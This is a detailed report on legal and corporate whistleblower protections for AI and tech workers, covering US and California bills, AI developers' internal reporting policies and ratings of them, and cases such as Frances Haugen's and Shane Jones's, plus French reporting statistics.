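The U.S. Senate text of the bill covers almost any employer engaged in commerce, whereas SB 53 is limited to companies that train the largest models. An engineer at a small chatbot company could therefore use the bill. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

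The wording on danger has a weakness, because the worker must report a *failure to respond* to the danger. If an engineer discovers a serious problem at 9 a.m. and tells a manager at 10, the manager hasn't yet had time to respond, so there is no failure to report. A court might still protect the engineer, since Congress plainly wants people to raise problems early, but the bill would be clearer if it also protected reports of the danger itself. In this respect the bill resembles Dutch law.

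A worker could report to a supervisor, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. A worker who faced retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Workers who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes their legal costs.

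Under the bill, employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or to force workers into private arbitration first. The bill would help people who want to warn the government, but it would do less for someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted to be free to warn the public, because it does not protect public disclosure. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

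AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would extend the bill to everyone who has access to an AI system under a written agreement, which could include an outside researcher whom the company doesn't pay. The amendments would also protect people who lawfully help a colleague make a report, or who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

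Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the end of November. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

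#### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released this draft in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes protection for employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal AI law. The remedies, including double back pay, are similar to those in Grassley's bill. As described there, however, the draft would not protect a worker who reported a danger that broke no law.

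The draft could also have affected workers in California, because it would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws that the draft would "federalize", and states that it would preserve general labour laws. Section 740 in New York and Section 1102.5 in California should therefore have survived, but SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risks might not have. A federal rule limited to breaches would have been a poor replacement.

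The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists audits, risk frameworks and incident reports among the act's requirements, but no protection for whistleblowers. None of the separate bills had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

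Trahan has since begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte's support. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, under the new approach, state laws that are more protective than the federal rules would remain in force. That would be safer for whistleblowers in California. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a Republican president can veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

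### The chatbot engineer in New York and California

Suppose the 300-person chatbot company has an office in each of the two states, and an engineer in each office sees the test results on teenagers' suicidal thoughts a week before the release.

The New York engineer has a strong claim to protection under Section 740. The tests identify a particular danger, the users at risk and how often the problem occurs, and the claim does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product. The engineer should send the results to a supervisor in writing and can then use the attorney general's portal. Notice may not be required, because the managers already know about the results and have decided to go ahead, but a short email would avoid a later argument about it.

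The California engineer needs to identify a breach, because SB 53's protection for reports of danger is unlikely to help. A company of this size has probably not trained one of the largest models. Even at a frontier developer, the harm would come from separate conversations rather than a single incident that injured more than 50 people.

A different California law, SB 243, is more useful. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing them from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. If this chatbot counts as a companion chatbot, the engineer can argue that the company is about to release a version whose protocol doesn't work. The company might reply that SB 243 doesn't require the protocol to be perfect, but the engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a violation. If the company advertises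 the chatbot as safe for teenagers, the engineer could also have grounds to suspect a breach of consumer protection law.

The California engineer should therefore name these laws in a report to a manager and, if necessary, to the state attorney general. If the engineer writes only that the new version is dangerous, the company can argue that Section 1102.5 does not apply. The same message would probably be enough in New York.

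When the poor performance review arrives six months later, the California engineer will have to show that the report probably contributed to it. Good reviews before the report and a manager's angry reply to the report would help. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have given the same review without the report. The engineer could also try to rely on the federal consumer product statute, though there is doubt about whether a chatbot is an "article". The 180 days to complain under that statute would run from the review.

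Grassley's bill would largely remove the difference between the two offices. The managers saw evidence of a substantial and specific danger and decided to release the chatbot anyway, so either engineer could reasonably report that they failed to respond appropriately.

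## What do AI developers' own reporting policies promise?

OpenAI lets staff report any safety risk from its technology, whether or not it breaks the law, and promises not to punish them for it. Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its own safety rules. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have said they have some arrangement for raising concerns, but none had published a full whistleblowing policy by mid-2026. A company's policy can cover dangers that the law leaves out, but employees may be unable to enforce it in court.

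### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees earn gradually. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement was confidential, so few outsiders knew about it.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and the practice became public that month. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

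A second complaint followed in July, when whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made staff give up their right to government whistleblower rewards. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop people from reporting to regulators. OpenAI published its reporting policy a few months later.

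The second complaint was legally more serious because the whistleblowers alleged a breach of federal law. A promise not to criticise a former employer in public can be lawful in the United States, so by retreating on that point, OpenAI gave its staff some freedom that the law might not have. However, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, that it still uses such promises where both sides agree not to criticise each other. It also said that its confidentiality clauses can limit public disclosure, but not reports inside the company or to regulators. Both answers appear in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

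### The four requests in Right to Warn

The open letter Right to Warn appeared in June 2024, between the two complaints. Its signatories, who included Kokotajlo, asked AI companies to:

1. stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop withholding earned shares or pay from critics;
2. set up an anonymous process through which current and former employees can reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
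3. support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. Employees would have to decide for themselves when the other processes had failed, and the information they published might help a rival or an attacker. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure, and cites the technology's importance to US national security. But the request has a partial precedent in the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which already protects some people who go public after an authority has failed to act. The directive also sets deadlines, which reduce the uncertainty about when a process has failed.

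### OpenAI: any danger, but not always an investigation

OpenAI's first policy (2024) was three pages long and dealt largely with misconduct. Its current policy, issued in January (2026), is 13 pages long and applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any risk of harm to customers, other people or society from OpenAI's technology. The examples include weak safeguards against a known risk and gaps in testing before a launch. Workers can raise a concern even if no one has broken a law, as long as they reasonably believe it requires more attention.

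OpenAI handles reports of danger differently from reports of misconduct. When a worker reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. The worker should normally get an update within 30 days.

When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults technical experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the matter to senior leaders, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group or a board safety committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and this part of the policy has no deadlines.

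Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company had copied OpenAI's policy. If the engineer reported the test results on teenagers' suicidal thoughts, and Compliance found that the managers who approved the release had read them, Compliance could close the matter without deciding whether the release was safe. The process would be much more useful in a case where someone had kept the results from those managers.

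This approach is defensible, because someone who investigates fraud may be a poor judge of how much risk is acceptable in a chatbot, and a company can't reopen every decision that an employee dislikes. But an engineer who thinks managers have made a reckless decision needs someone independent to examine the decision itself.

Even under a policy that covers lawful dangers, the engineer could get a fuller process by identifying a broken rule. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so a credible report that managers deliberately skipped a required test should lead to an investigation.

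#### Anonymity, authorities and the press

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, and workers can use it to report anonymously. The company can send questions to the person reporting through the line without learning who they are, and it says it has no access to the technical data that might identify them.

Employees can also go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith. The policy mentions members of Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, including for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". It treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct.

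An appendix adds terms for particular countries, but European staff shouldn't rely on it alone. It suggests that the law may protect someone who goes to the press after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. Under the directive, an internal report alone does not meet the condition on prior reporting. An employee who followed the appendix, told only the company and then called a journalist might have no protection unless another condition applied.

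The EU terms also apply only in countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, whereas the directive's ban on retaliation has no such minimum. The appendix has a separate entry for Ireland that mentions dangers to health and safety. It has no entry for France, so an employee in Paris would not learn from it that French law protects reports of a threat to the general interest.

### Anthropic: breaches of its own safety policy

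Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praises the company as the first in AI to do so without pressure from a scandal or regulators. The absence of regulatory pressure is debatable, because California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, took effect two weeks later. However, SB 53 does not require a company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

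Anthropic's reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic has not published. The reporting policy is written for employees and board members, and AIWI thinks it probably extends to research partners too. People can report anonymously through a system run by an outside company, NAVEX, but their reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer.

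AI developers' reporting policies protect employees who report breaches of the company's own safety policy. This protection can cover more than the law does, but it depends on what the safety policy requires, and the company can change those requirements.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An employee who saw the company continue past a danger threshold might have been able to report a breach of the old version but not of the new one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such commitments. The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July, so an employee would need to check which version applied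 at the time of the suspected breach.

#### How easy is it to show that a company broke its own framework?

Vague wording can make a breach hard to identify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

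The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, an employee can hardly report a breach when it considers one briefly and then continues development. A promise to finish a named test before release is much easier to check.

The frameworks also often leave it unclear who could act on a warning. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

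Stelling and colleagues assessed what the documents promised, not what the companies did, so the scores don't measure how safe the companies are. The comparison with nuclear power is also demanding for such a young industry. But an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

### Policies that outsiders cannot read

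Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's public code of conduct lists where employees and contractors can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company said its internal policies cover credible safety concerns even if no specific policy has been violated.

Meta shares its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy only with the people the policy covers. In 2026, it told the Institute that it was developing another procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and "specific and substantial" dangers arising from catastrophic risk. Reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Employees might reasonably worry that they would be reporting to the executives whose decisions they want to question.

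xAI has stated that its employees can warn government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". But when the Institute asked in 2025 what its internal policy covered, xAI selected only violations of laws and regulations. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

Mistral, which also did not answer, says on its website that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel. Sapin II already requires a company of Mistral's size to have an internal procedure, so its French staff learn little from this. Mistral complained to Axios that the Institute's index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. That may be a fair objection to some of the safety ratings, but it doesn't explain why the company keeps its whistleblower policy private.

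The table combines the published policies with what the companies have told the Institute.

| Developer | Is the policy public? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Who handles the report? | Can it be anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, but without a formal investigation | Compliance, with technical experts | Yes |
| Anthropic | Only the part on its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, if it breaches that policy; Anthropic says its wider rules cover other safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes |
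| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Yes, according to the company | No public details for AI safety reports | Yes, according to the company |
| Meta | No, only its code of conduct and harassment policy | The planned procedure would cover catastrophic risks | Governance staff and senior AI executives, under the planned procedure | Yes, under the planned procedure |
| xAI | No | Perhaps, for an imminent threat reported to the government | The compliance or legal department | Yes, according to the company |
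| Mistral | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, according to the company |

In the 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the option that they broadly protect external disclosure when internal channels fail, which the question illustrated with disclosure to regulators, journalists and campaign groups. xAI claimed to protect only reports to a competent authority. OpenAI added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies, and the Institute later found no protection for public disclosure in Anthropic's published policy. For an employee who wants to speak to a journalist, the text of the policy and the law are therefore a safer guide than the company's survey answer.

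### How outsiders have rated the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, based on international standards, the EU directive and some questions specific to AI. It sorts the points into five groups and appears to weight the groups equally. It published the first scores below in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and later revised the assessment twice.

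| Developer | July 2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | 0.5 |

For comparison, the Institute gave ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, 8.35 in July 2025.

The rise in scores since then is encouraging, but it does not show how much the policies have improved, because the Institute counts survey answers as evidence. A company can gain points by describing a policy that nobody outside can read. Google's score more than tripled in a year, although the company did not publish its policy. In 2026 Google received full marks for protecting public disclosure, while OpenAI, whose rules on the subject are public, received half marks.

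The Institute also seems to have made at least one mistake, giving OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which the Integrity Line offers. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. The differences between the top three companies are therefore too small to guide anyone's choice of employer.

The gap between those three and xAI or Mistral is more informative, but part of it exists because the Institute gives zero where it finds no information. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company treats its staff worse. The Institute has also long argued for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, as Axios points out, so it is not a neutral observer.

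None of the companies scored any points for measuring whether its reporting system works, for example by tracking retaliation or asking whistleblowers if they were satisfied. This finding hardly depends on how the Institute weighs its evidence.

#### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025. OpenAI was then the only leading AI developer that had published a reporting policy, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI. More than 35 signatories have joined the campaign, including academics and former employees of AI companies.

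In *AI Companies*, AIWI's campaign asks developers first for their reporting policies and then for evidence of results, such as the number of reports, what happened to them and how many people left the company after making one. No leading AI developer regularly publishes such figures. The request is not unreasonable, since a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, cited by AIWI, found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

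In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judges OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI developer and finds that it wholly or partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received them. AIWI's main remaining criticisms are that the Compliance team may not be independent of management and that a worker who disagrees with the outcome has no clear way to appeal.

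### Do employees know about the policies?

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

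These answers describe what worries people, but AIWI gives no figures showing how common the worries are. People who talk to a whistleblowing organisation may also trust their employer less than their colleagues do. A larger survey, which AIWI designed with Coventry University for staff at several leading developers, is under way. AIWI plans to publish a report that will not compare companies, but no results appear to be available yet.

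### What a policy adds to the law

A policy can add most to the law by covering more subjects. Suppose a designer at OpenAI in San Francisco notices that a chatbot encourages some users to stop taking their medication, but can't identify any law that this breaks. OpenAI's policy covers a report about the problem, but California's general whistleblower law would probably not protect one. SB 53 protects warnings about danger only if they come from certain staff and concern catastrophes.

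A policy can also offer a faster answer or a more independent recipient. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days, compared with the directive's seven days, and it may contact workers 30 to 45 days after certain investigations to ask about retaliation. A company could go further by sending safety reports to outside experts with the power to inform the board. Right to Warn asked for a process that included an independent organisation, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sends reports to one under its published policy.

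Other promises mostly repeat what the law already requires:

- OpenAI's anonymous line meets a requirement of SB 53, though the company adds something by opening it to everyone.
- Meta's planned procedure for catastrophic risks uses almost the same words as SB 53.
- OpenAI's EU appendix largely restates the directive, which applies whether or not the company mentions it.
- A promise not to use contracts to block reports to regulators adds little in the EU, where such contract terms have no effect on protected reports.

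Repeating the law can still help, because employees are more likely to read a company policy than a statute. But a policy may leave out some of their rights. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires during an investigation, or the duty to remind staff of their rights every year. OpenAI may do both in practice, and staff entitled to them under SB 53 keep that right even though the policy omits them.

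#### What it cannot replace

If OpenAI demoted the designer a month after the report, the company itself would decide whether its managers had broken the policy's ban on retaliation. AIWI warns that a policy does not normally create legally enforceable rights unless the company clearly says it does and does not disclaim them in the employment contract. American technology companies commonly include such a disclaimer. The designer's lawyer might argue that the policy was a binding promise, but would have a much easier case if a statute protected the report.

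The law can give internal reports less protection than a company's policy does. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial misconduct, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who suspects that the company is misleading investors about its safety tests, and reports this only internally as the policy encourages, might therefore not be protected by the Act, though other laws may still help.

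The company's lawyers may also join the investigation. Their duty is to the company, and AIWI notes that nothing in OpenAI's policy stops the company from claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report. An employee who later sues might then be unable to see what managers said about them. AIWI recommends getting independent legal advice before raising a high-stakes concern. That seems sensible when a job and unvested shares are at risk, but it would be excessive for every odd test result an engineer wants to discuss with a manager.

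An employee can sometimes benefit from both the policy and the law by reporting the danger and any suspected breach together. The designer could explain what the chatbot told its users and add that the company's advertising may have misled them about its safety. The first point would bring the report under OpenAI's policy, and the second would give a court grounds to protect the designer if the designer had reasonable cause to believe it.

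## Do these rights work in practice?

Employees' warnings have led technology companies to change products and have prompted public investigations. It is much harder to establish how often warnings succeed, or how often the people who give them suffer for it. The best-known cases are unusual, and most official statistics record the number of reports but not whether the danger was addressed or what happened to the worker.

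### Four warnings about technology products

#### Instagram and teenagers

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in May 2021. They included research in which about a third of teenage girls with body image problems said that Instagram made them feel worse. Haugen gave documents to the Wall Street Journal and filed complaints with the SEC, the US financial regulator. The Journal began publishing articles about the documents in September, and Haugen testified to a US Senate subcommittee in October.

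Frances Haugen's complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that Facebook had misled investors because its public statements about harm to teenagers did not match its own research. She could therefore report a danger to teenagers as a suspected breach of securities law, which protects people who report to the SEC but generally not people who give documents to a newspaper.

Facebook replied that the articles misrepresented its research and that some of the findings came from only 40 teenagers. It also said that one survey had covered 12 problems, and that for 11 of them, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. These are fair points, since the research recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram and could not prove that it had harmed them. But without Haugen, outsiders would not have seen the evidence or been able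 to argue about how to interpret it.

Within weeks of the first articles, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for younger children. State attorneys general opened an investigation in November 2021. Two years later, more than 30 states sued the company, by then called Meta, alleging that it had knowingly harmed young users. Meta denies the allegation.

#### Microsoft's image generator

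In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. He reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him to contact OpenAI. He then published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, but took the letter down when Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

Jones wrote to members of Congress in January 2024, and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Microsoft's board in March. According to CNBC, his tests had produced sexualised images of women in violent scenes and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and to stop rating the app as suitable for everyone.

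The images did not clearly break any law. The age rating gave Jones a better argument, because a company that markets an unsuitable product as safe for children may be deceiving consumers. The FTC can act against such deception, but the law that gives it this power does not protect employees who report it. A rule that protected only safety staff, like California's rule on warnings of catastrophe, would not have helped Jones either, because he had tested the tool in his spare time.

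Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its own policies. OpenAI said the technique Jones had found did not bypass its safety systems. Within days of CNBC's article, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that produced the images. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the change after three months of complaints had failed to, though Microsoft may already have been working on it.

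#### Children in virtual reality

In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta researchers had given Congress documents about children's safety in virtual reality. The researchers alleged that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research that might reveal harm. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the researchers to delete the recording.

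Meta replied that the researchers had chosen documents that supported a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022, including some on young people's safety, and that privacy rules could require it to delete data about children under 13. Meta could have approved that many studies and its lawyers could still have removed material from them, as alleged. The privacy argument is stronger, although a company could delete a child's personal details and still keep a record of the danger.

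The researchers could cite American privacy law on children under 13, but their main concern was that Meta was avoiding knowledge of harm. This is a difficult problem for any system that relies on insiders, because employees have much less to report if the company never tests for harm.

#### A disputed dismissal at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the executive who led its product policy team. According to the Wall Street Journal, she had opposed a planned feature that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and worried about its effects on users and the safeguards against sexual material involving children. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

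Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A dismissal soon after an objection may be retaliation, but an employee who raises a concern can also commit misconduct. The burden of proof could therefore decide such a case, and it favours the employee less in California, where OpenAI is based, than under the EU's Whistleblower Directive. A warning about the effects of erotic conversations on adults might not even be protected in California, because such conversations are generally legal.

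### Retaliation in 30 well-known cases

Individual cases show how retaliation and corporate change can happen, but not how common they are. Beri and Baker looked for patterns in a random sample of 30 notable whistleblowers from lists compiled by an American campaign group and Wikipedia. They researched most cases for 90 minutes to three hours each, using interviews, news articles and academic work.

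Research on famous whistleblowing cases found retaliation in 57–67% of them. It also found that whistleblowers moved from internal to external reports. Other research that did not concentrate on famous cases found the same pattern, which suggests that many whistleblowers go to an authority or a journalist after an internal report has failed.

Choosing well-known cases could bias the retaliation figure in either direction. A dismissal or a lawsuit can make a case famous, which would make retaliation look more common than it is. But the sample also leaves out people whose employers silenced them before anyone heard the warning. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

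The study is more useful for understanding why people hesitate to report. At least 43% of cases involved fear of retaliation, at least 40% involved doubt that anyone would act on the report, and at least 47% involved social pressure, such as the risk of losing colleagues' respect. The true figures may be much higher, because Beri and Baker often could not establish whether someone had felt these pressures. The figures also cover only people who reported, and colleagues who stayed silent may well have felt the same pressures more strongly.

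Legal protection addresses the first of these fears better than the others. A court can order compensation for a dismissal, but it cannot make colleagues friendly or give a regulator enough staff to read a report. It also cannot easily undo the effects on a whistleblower's health. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom described stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

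### More reports in France, but hardly more investigations

French figures cover many more people than the 30 case studies, and most of these people are not famous. The Défenseur des droits received 71 requests for guidance or protection in 2017 and 929 in 2025. Most of the increase came after Parliament strengthened Sapin II in 2022. Half of the requests in 2024 and 2025 concerned private employment, and 27% concerned public employment.

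The other authorities that receive external reports have also become much busier. Of the 41 or so bodies on the government's list, 25 now receive more than 25 reports a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the Defender of Rights for guidance or protection | 519 | 929 |
| Reports and enquiries received by the 25 busiest authorities | 4,709 | 10,558 |
| Investigations opened after external reports | 1,198 | 1,228 |
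| Cases that these authorities referred to a prosecutor | 25 | 53 |

The number of reports and enquiries more than doubled in a year, while investigations rose by less than 3%. One explanation is that authorities have had little or no increase in resources. Another is that many of the new reports do not belong in the system. The authorities used their whistleblower procedure for only about 40% of the reports and enquiries they received. For example, savers ask the financial markets regulator whether an investment is a scam, and patients complain to the medical council about their doctor.

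The anti-corruption agency received 2,257 reports in 2025, and only 11% were usable and within its remit. It referred 18 to a prosecutor and sent 50 to other bodies that could deal with the problem. It has since set up an online form that guides people through making a report, which may help more than a general appeal to come forward.

Reports can still lead to inspections and sanctions. The inspectorate for social affairs told the Defender that whistleblowers had played a significant part in getting inspections started, especially in public health. In one case, an employee gave the nursing council recordings of a nurse mistreating a vulnerable person, and the council struck the nurse off its register.

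#### Are the authorities ready for a warning about AI?

The totals cover everything from tax fraud to animal medicine, so they do not show how many people warned about a dangerous product. But they suggest which authorities have experience of handling reports. The consumer protection directorate and the data protection authority are among the 25 busiest. Santé publique France, the public health agency, and ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, are not. The Défenseur des droits describes the activity of authorities outside the 25 as nil or almost nil.

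The Haute Autorité de santé, which evaluates health care, is listed among the busier authorities, but in 2025 it forwarded almost every report it received without examining it first. An engineer who warned it about a faulty diagnostic tool might therefore have to wait while the report moved to another office, leaving patients at risk.

### What happened to the health alert commission

France once had a national commission, CNDASPE, specifically for warnings about public health and the environment. The 2013 law that gave workers a right of alert also created the commission to pass warnings from the public to ministers and follow up on the ministers' response. Individuals, researchers and associations could write to it.

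The commission never handled many warnings. In 2020 it received 16 complete files, according to CNDASPE's *Rapport annuel 2020*. It sent three to the responsible ministers, closed three without further action, closed three more after learning that local authorities were already dealing with the problem, and directed one person elsewhere. Five were still under examination, and the published breakdown does not account for the remaining file. Another 18 messages contained too little information to open a file.

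The files the commission had finished took about four months on average, which it admitted was too long. It had 19 unpaid members and the equivalent of two full-time staff, provided by a government department. Its president and vice-president together worked about 1,100 unpaid hours a year. Some local authorities did not answer its questions, so it sensibly used its only real power and began to publish a list of warnings that had received no reply.

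By January 2025 the commission could no longer receive warnings securely. *Indépendance de la CNDASPE*, a written question to the government from Belluco, a member of parliament, reported the commission's complaint that its host department had switched off its secure reporting site. The ministry had also said it could not replace the one person who had run the secretariat. Belluco suspected that someone was deliberately obstructing the commission's work.

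Two months later the government proposed to abolish the commission. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CS1334* (2025) gives two reasons: the 2016 whistleblower law had already removed the commission's legal basis for collecting warnings, and keeping it alongside the newer list of authorities confused people. The argument has some merit, because a worker who wrote to the commission, which was not on the list, could not be sure that the letter counted as a protected external report. But the government could have solved that problem by adding the commission to the list.

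Parliament voted in April 2026 to abolish the commission. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2026), the final text of the bill, repeals the articles that created the commission, with effect two months after promulgation. According to CNGTC, the national council of commercial court clerks, the bill became law on 26 May, after the Constitutional Council struck down 23 articles in full and two in part. Unless the Council removed the paragraph on the commission, the commission legally ceased to exist in late July.

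The commission handled so few warnings that its disappearance will probably make little difference to the total. But it was able to bring together doctors, lawyers and researchers to consider dangers that fit no single regulator's remit. Many warnings about AI will probably concern such dangers.

### What American figures count

The most detailed American figures concern financial wrongdoing. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid rewards to 47 people. The SEC pays a reward only when a tip leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, which can take years, so the other tips were not necessarily false.

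The same programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. It can fund rewards from penalties because financial misconduct often leads to large fines. A dangerous product that breaks no law leads to no fine, however many people it injures, so an employee who reported it would get no reward under a scheme like this.

Workers file retaliation complaints under the federal law on consumer products with the Department of Labor. The department's statistics list complaints as upheld, dismissed, settled or withdrawn, but these categories do not reliably show how many complaints had merit. An employer may settle to avoid legal costs even if it did nothing wrong, and a worker may withdraw a strong complaint after finding another job. A worker can also take the case to federal court if the department has not decided within 210 days, and the outcome then does not appear among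 the department's decisions.

These statistics also don't measure whether warnings work, because they count only workers who suffered retaliation and complained about it. They leave out, for example, an employee who persuades a toaster company to fix a dangerous fault and keeps their job.

### Winning a case can still leave the worker worse off

*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), the largest recent study of European practice, found that legal rights often fail when a worker needs a remedy. The study, published by Transparency International and two partners, drew on court cases and the work of 19 national experts. According to Nowers's summary of the findings, workers rarely get their old job back, and compensation is often slow, capped or hard to obtain. Authorities often lack the power to prevent retaliation or punish it properly.

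Penalties range from €15 to €1 million, but courts and authorities rarely impose them and usually set them near the bottom of the range. A fine of a few thousand euros would hardly affect a large technology company. Having to reinstate an engineer, or pay several years of lost salary and shares, would be a stronger deterrent.

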